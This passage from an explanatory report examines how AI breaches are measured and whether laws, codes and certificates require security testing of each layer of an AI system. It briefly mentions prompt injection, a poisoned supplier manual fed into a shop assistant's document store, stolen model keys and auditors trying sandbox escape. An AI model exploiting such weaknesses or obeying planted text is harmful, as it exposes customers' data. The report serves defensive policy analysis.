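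IBM also reports that 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. That number means little without knowing how many other organisations lacked them too. Only 40% of the whole sample used access controls on AI models and data, so a rough comparison is possible:

| | Organisations | With an AI breach | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI access controls | About 361 | About 110 | 31% |
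| With AI access controls | About 241 | About 10 | 4% |

The difference is large, but hindsight may explain part of it, because an organisation that has just had an AI breach is likely to say that its controls weren't "proper". IBM may also have based the 92% and the 40% on differently worded questions, and it has a commercial interest because it sells data security software. The comparison also concerns controls rather than tests. A test with two accounts can reveal a missing control, but a company can have good controls that nobody has tested.

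### AI tools that nobody approved

In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 19% of organisations had confirmed an AI security incident, and 44% of those incidents came from shadow AI, which is staff use of AI tools without company approval. Help Net Security reports that shadow AI ranked ahead of data poisoning and prompt injection, and that many organisations couldn't say whether they'd had an incident. The 44% is based on the roughly 86 respondents who had confirmed one, so its margin of error is around ten points.

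This ranking is very different from the one in Cobalt's penetration tests, where prompt injection is the most common AI flaw. Shadow AI can't appear in those results. Suppose an employee of the shop installs a browser extension that summarises text, then pastes a spreadsheet of customer complaints into it. No test covers the extension because the people who set the scope don't know it exists. Even if they knew, the shop couldn't authorise an attack on the company that runs it. There may also be no flaw to find, since the extension worked as designed.

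An asset inventory is unlikely to solve this. Joe Brinkley of Cobalt told Help Net Security that these inventories look for managed servers and known network addresses, whereas traffic to an unapproved AI tool looks like normal web browsing. He recommends checking network traffic and DNS logs (records of the domain names computers look up) and monitoring staff computers for unknown browser plug-ins. A red team that started from an employee's laptop might also find the extension, but only by chance.

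More testing would therefore do little about the largest cause in Cobalt's survey. An organization has to discover the tool before it can either block it or approve it and ask the vendor for evidence of testing.

Callahan's *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* cites a very similar figure from IBM's 2026 study. The two figures don't corroborate each other, because Cobalt's 44% is a share of confirmed AI incidents, while Callahan describes the 43% as a share of all breaches. The 43% is about twice the share of organisations that reported an attack on their AI, so it must include many cases in which the AI tool wasn't the target.

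### Can incidents reveal neglect?

A list of incidents can't show by itself that a lack of testing caused them. Suppose 1,000 companies have a vector database and 200 have tested it. If testing made no difference and 5% of each group had a breach, there would be 40 breaches among the untested databases and 10 among the tested ones. Untested databases would account for 80% of the breaches only because they make up 80% of the databases.

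To learn whether testing helps, we would need the breach rates for tested and untested components, as in the comparison of access controls above. No source records both testing and incidents for the same components. HackerOne's survey links the two only for whole organisations, which may differ in many other ways. Companies could supply the missing data with fairly little effort by stating in every incident report whether their last test covered the part that failed.

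The incidents that become public also tend to be the ones that are easy to notice. Anyone can scan the internet for an open database, and stolen model keys eventually produce a bill, which reached $1 million for some victims, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). In one case that Infobae describes, thieves tried a key within 30 minutes, made at most 120 calls a day for the next few days, and then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. Copying the shop's vector database would not cause a spike like this, so the data layer may have more incidents than the public record suggests.

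Other flaws stay hidden because vendors fix them quietly. The flaws in the agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, for example, led to no public advisory. Flaws specific to AI may be especially likely to go unreported, because vendors often repair them on their own servers, so customers have nothing to install. Public databases can't correct for this. The AI Incident Database, which Piao and colleagues compared with vendors' policies, has an entry on Lilli that includes CodeWall's own account. There would probably be no entry if CodeWall had said nothing.

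An experiment published in November 2026 gives some idea of what goes unseen. HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent nearly two million requests to AI services, each containing a unique fake secret, such as a password or a private web address, and watched for anyone who used one. *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports signs of compromise at three or more companies that host models. Strangers sometimes tried the passwords within hours. Some of the secrets may have leaked from resellers that kept logs, rather than the hosts. Somebody also opened some of the web addresses several days after Moore sent them, even though he had used a setting meant to prevent storage.

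The shop could use the same method on the part of its system that it isn't allowed to attack. It could put a fake staff password in a few test conversations and set an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. If the alarm went off, the shop would know that somebody had read the conversations, but not at which point along the route. If it didn't, the shop would learn much less, since a thief may copy a conversation and never try the password.

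## Do laws and standards require every layer to be tested?

No major law or standard requires a company to test each of the four layers of an AI system. Most require security in general terms, and the testing they specify is mainly of the model. The UK's voluntary code of practice comes closest to covering a whole product.

A duty to secure something is weaker than a duty to test it. If the online shop puts a password on its vector database, it has taken a step to secure the database. A duty to test would also require the shop to check whether the password can be bypassed and whether the database returns passages to people who shouldn't see them.

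### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of a medical device. The rules mainly bind the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs crafted to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

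These examples concern the model and its training data. The general wording about vulnerabilities should also cover a missing ownership check or an unpatched server, but the article doesn't mention document stores, tools or serving software. The shop's poisoned supplier manual, for example, isn't training data, so a lawyer would have to argue that it counts as a crafted input.

Article 15 doesn't mention penetration tests either. However, Article 9 of the same Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, partly to make sure that the systems meet the Act's technical requirements, including those in Article 15. Providers must therefore test the security of these systems, but they can largely choose the method and depth. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists cybersecurity tests among the ways to demonstrate compliance.

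*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's security rules. One difficulty is how to measure cybersecurity. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of it, but names only accuracy and robustness when it instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested for, so buyers should learn that level, but not necessarily which layers were tested.

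The tester usually doesn't have to be independent. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Some biometric systems and some products, including many medical devices, need an outside assessor, but the Act doesn't specifically require a penetration test as part of that assessment.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules would have started to apply. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

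Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption could leave a large gap. The rules might cover a product like McHire, the recruitment chatbot whose staff login accepted "123456", if a company used it to screen applicants in the EU. But a vendor that launched such a product in 2027 and kept its design much the same might never have to meet Article 15.

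The shop's support assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, but the shop is still subject to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Since 2018, Article 32 has required organisations that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security measures. This covers the stored conversations and the customer-record tool, but it doesn't require a penetration test or an outside tester.

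### The most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act binds providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means a small number of large developers. They must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, according to INNOQ's *Article 55*. They must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The article therefore requires developers to test the model but only to secure the infrastructure.

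These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list. Developers that don't sign must show compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

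The security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is much more specific than the Act. It covers software updates, encryption of the model's weights, background checks on staff, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. It also contains three measures that involve testing the developer's defences:

- regular security reviews by outsiders, if the developer's own expertise is inadequate
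- frequent red teaming, to check network and physical access and look for gaps
- bug bounties for public-facing endpoints, the addresses through which outsiders reach a service

All three apply only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in its report to the AI Office. It may also skip the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for the commitment's purpose of preventing the theft of dangerous models, but it doesn't account for customers' conversations on the same servers.

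The code is stricter about testing the model than about reviewing security. Outside evaluators must take part in testing the model unless it is similar to one already judged safe, or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but gives no such figure for security reviews. It calls for outside security reviewers only when the developer lacks expertise, so a developer with a good security team could follow the code without ever hiring a penetration tester.

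Booth and Woolslayer, who work for HackerOne, write in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that the company recommended red teaming, disclosure policies and bug bounties while experts were drafting the code. HackerOne has a commercial interest in these measures, but that doesn't make them bad, and bug bounties are one of the few measures that could catch an ordinary web flaw in a chatbot.

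The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice leaves out most of what a customer adds to a model. *Will the General Purpose AI Code of Practice Create Safer AI Models* warns that organisations connecting a model to their own data remain responsible for leaks and poisoning that the code doesn't cover. A customer therefore can't treat the developer's signing of the code as evidence that its own vector database is secure.

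### The UK code and the ETSI standard

In January 2025, DSIT published the UK's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which has 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. Most of its duties fall on developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy one. The shop would probably be both, since it wrote and runs the assistant.

The code's ninth principle requires developers to make sure that every model, application and system they release has gone through security testing. Operators must test again before deployment. Developers should share their findings with operators, which would help the shop decide what to test itself. The code recommends but does not require that developers and operators use independent testers with relevant skills.

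Other principles cover the remaining layers, but mostly as things to protect rather than test. Companies should keep an inventory of their assets, protect their data, secure their infrastructure and manage risks from suppliers. They must also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined gave outsiders no way to report a flaw, so this requirement alone would make a large difference if vendors followed it.

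ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard keeps the 13 principles and makes them easier to cite in contracts outside the UK. It isn't a law, so it binds the shop only if the shop agrees to follow it, for instance because a large customer insists.

The weakness of both documents is that "tested" can mean very little, such as a week of hostile prompts in the chat box.

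### The White House accord

No US federal law requires security tests of AI systems in general. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord has no legal weight, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, though Trump called it "morally binding".

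The accord's "four layers of controls and audits" are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. They are unrelated to the four layers of an AI system. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that they have not agreed when the auditors must finish.

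The text gives security testing only a small place in these audits. According to the wording quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, companies monitor what their models can do in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and try to stop the models from hacking other systems. The auditor then assesses whether those controls work. "Cybersecurity" here mostly means the danger a model poses to other people's computers. Such an audit could have missed the flaw that exposed ChatGPT conversations in October, because it was in a web page and had nothing to do with how the model behaved.

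An auditor might still test some infrastructure. If a company relies on a sandbox to contain its model, a serious assessment would include trying to escape it. Whether auditors do this will depend on their contracts, because the accord doesn't specify a single testing method or appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The accord is also meant for companies "deploying" frontier models, which could include thousands of businesses. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring doubts whether these businesses will adopt it. It also notes that Illinois introduced safety audits and that California created a process for validating AI auditors. Both could make outside scrutiny more common, but an audit of safety procedures needn't include an attack on the product.

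### What a certificate covers

Most buyers never read these laws and codes. They ask a vendor for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate, and many assume it includes a penetration test.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. The criteria include penetration testing as one example of how management might check its controls but don't require it, although many auditors expect it.

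ISO 27001 certification shows that a company has a working system for managing information security. The standard's list of controls includes handling technical vulnerabilities and testing security during software development. The company decides which controls apply and must justify leaving any out. A penetration test is a common way to satisfy the testing control, but scans and code reviews may be enough.

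ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems. Its controls cover data quality, suppliers, and the verification and validation of each system. Validation can mean just measuring accuracy, so a company can hold the certificate without anyone having tested its AI by attacking it.

The company also largely defines the scope of all three. Suppose the shop obtained an ISO 27001 certificate for "the operation of the online store and order database" in 2025 and launched its assistant in 2026. The certificate may remain valid until 2028, but if the shop never added the assistant to the scope, the auditor had no reason to look at the vector database. Similarly, a SOC 2 report may name the AI developer as an outside service and leave that developer's controls out of the examination.

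Even when a component is in scope, an audit may miss its flaws. Paradox passed ISO 27001 and SOC 2 audits in 2019, and McHire's weak password still worked in 2025. Auditors typically check a sample of accounts and documents and don't try every login page.

A buyer should therefore ask for the certificate, its scope statement, and a letter from the penetration testers listing the AI components they attacked. If the vendor can't name any, the certificate is little evidence that its AI is secure.

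### Duties by layer

In the table, "secure" means the text calls for protecting the layer, and "test" means it also calls for some kind of test. A dash means the text contains no specific duty for that layer.

| Instrument | Model | Application | Data | Infrastructure | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Secure, test | Secure, test, in general terms | Secure, test; names only training data | Secure, test, in general terms | Usually not required |
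| AI Act, Article 55 | Secure, test | – | – | Secure | Not required |
| EU code for general-purpose models (voluntary) | Secure, test | Test public endpoints, as appropriate | Secure training data | Secure; test as appropriate | Usually for the model; conditional for security |
| GDPR, where personal data is involved | Secure, test | Secure, test | Secure, test | Secure, test | Not required |
| UK code and ETSI standard (voluntary) | Secure, test | Secure, test | Secure; test as part of the system | Secure; test as part of the system | Recommended |
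| White House accord (voluntary) | Assess controls on its behaviour | – | – | – | Required |
| SOC 2, within the agreed scope | Secure | Secure | Secure | Secure | Auditor, who needn't attack anything |
| ISO 27001, within the agreed scope | Secure | Secure; test during development | Secure | Secure | Auditor, who needn't attack anything |
| ISO 42001, within the agreed scope | Validate | Validate | Manage quality | Document | Auditor, who needn't attack anything |

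The GDPR covers the most layers in the table because it applies to any layer that handles personal data. Its testing requirement is also among the vaguest, so a company can argue that an annual scan is an appropriate test.

### Should testing of each layer be compulsory?

One argument for requiring a test of each layer is that companies leave parts out of a test's scope because nobody thought of them, as the shop did with its script for importing suppliers' manuals. A rule that named the data layer would have forced somebody there to consider the script. It would also help buyers, who can't see the scope of a vendor's test and mostly accept products without proof of testing.

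The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, already requires merchants that handle card data on their own systems to have penetration tests at least once a year and after significant changes. The tests must cover both the applications and the network, and the tester must be independent of the people who run those systems. A shop can therefore be required to test the server that takes card payments but have no comparable duty to test an AI assistant that can change delivery addresses.

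One good objection to fixed lists is that they age quickly, especially in AI. The AI Act became law in August 2024, three months before Anthropic introduced MCP, so a list of components from that summer would have omitted a standard that most cloud environments now contain. Lists of attacks also age. OWASP has revised its top ten more than once since Cobalt chose the categories it still uses.

The other objection is that companies will do the least that satisfies the rule. For the data layer, the shop could ask its assistant for a confidential file, record the refusal and count the layer as tested. That would be worse than openly leaving the layer untested if managers then believed the document store was safe. A shop with five employees also can't pay for the same tests as a bank.

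The first objection is much stronger against lists of attacks and products than against lists of layers. Prompt injection techniques change every few months, but a product with retrieval will always have code, a model, stored data and machines. A law could name the layers and leave the attacks to technical standards, which are easier to revise.

It is harder to prevent companies from testing only to satisfy a rule. I think the most useful rule would require vendors, at least for products sold to other businesses, to disclose who tested each layer, when, with what access and what they left out. "Not tested" would be a lawful answer, so a small company could comply cheaply and would have less reason to run a worthless test. Compulsory independent tests could then be limited to systems that can do serious harm, such as those classified as high-risk under the AI Act.

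A disclosure rule would also assign each layer to someone who can test it. If the shop and its AI developer each had to report on the parts they control, a buyer could compare the two reports and see which parts neither had tested.
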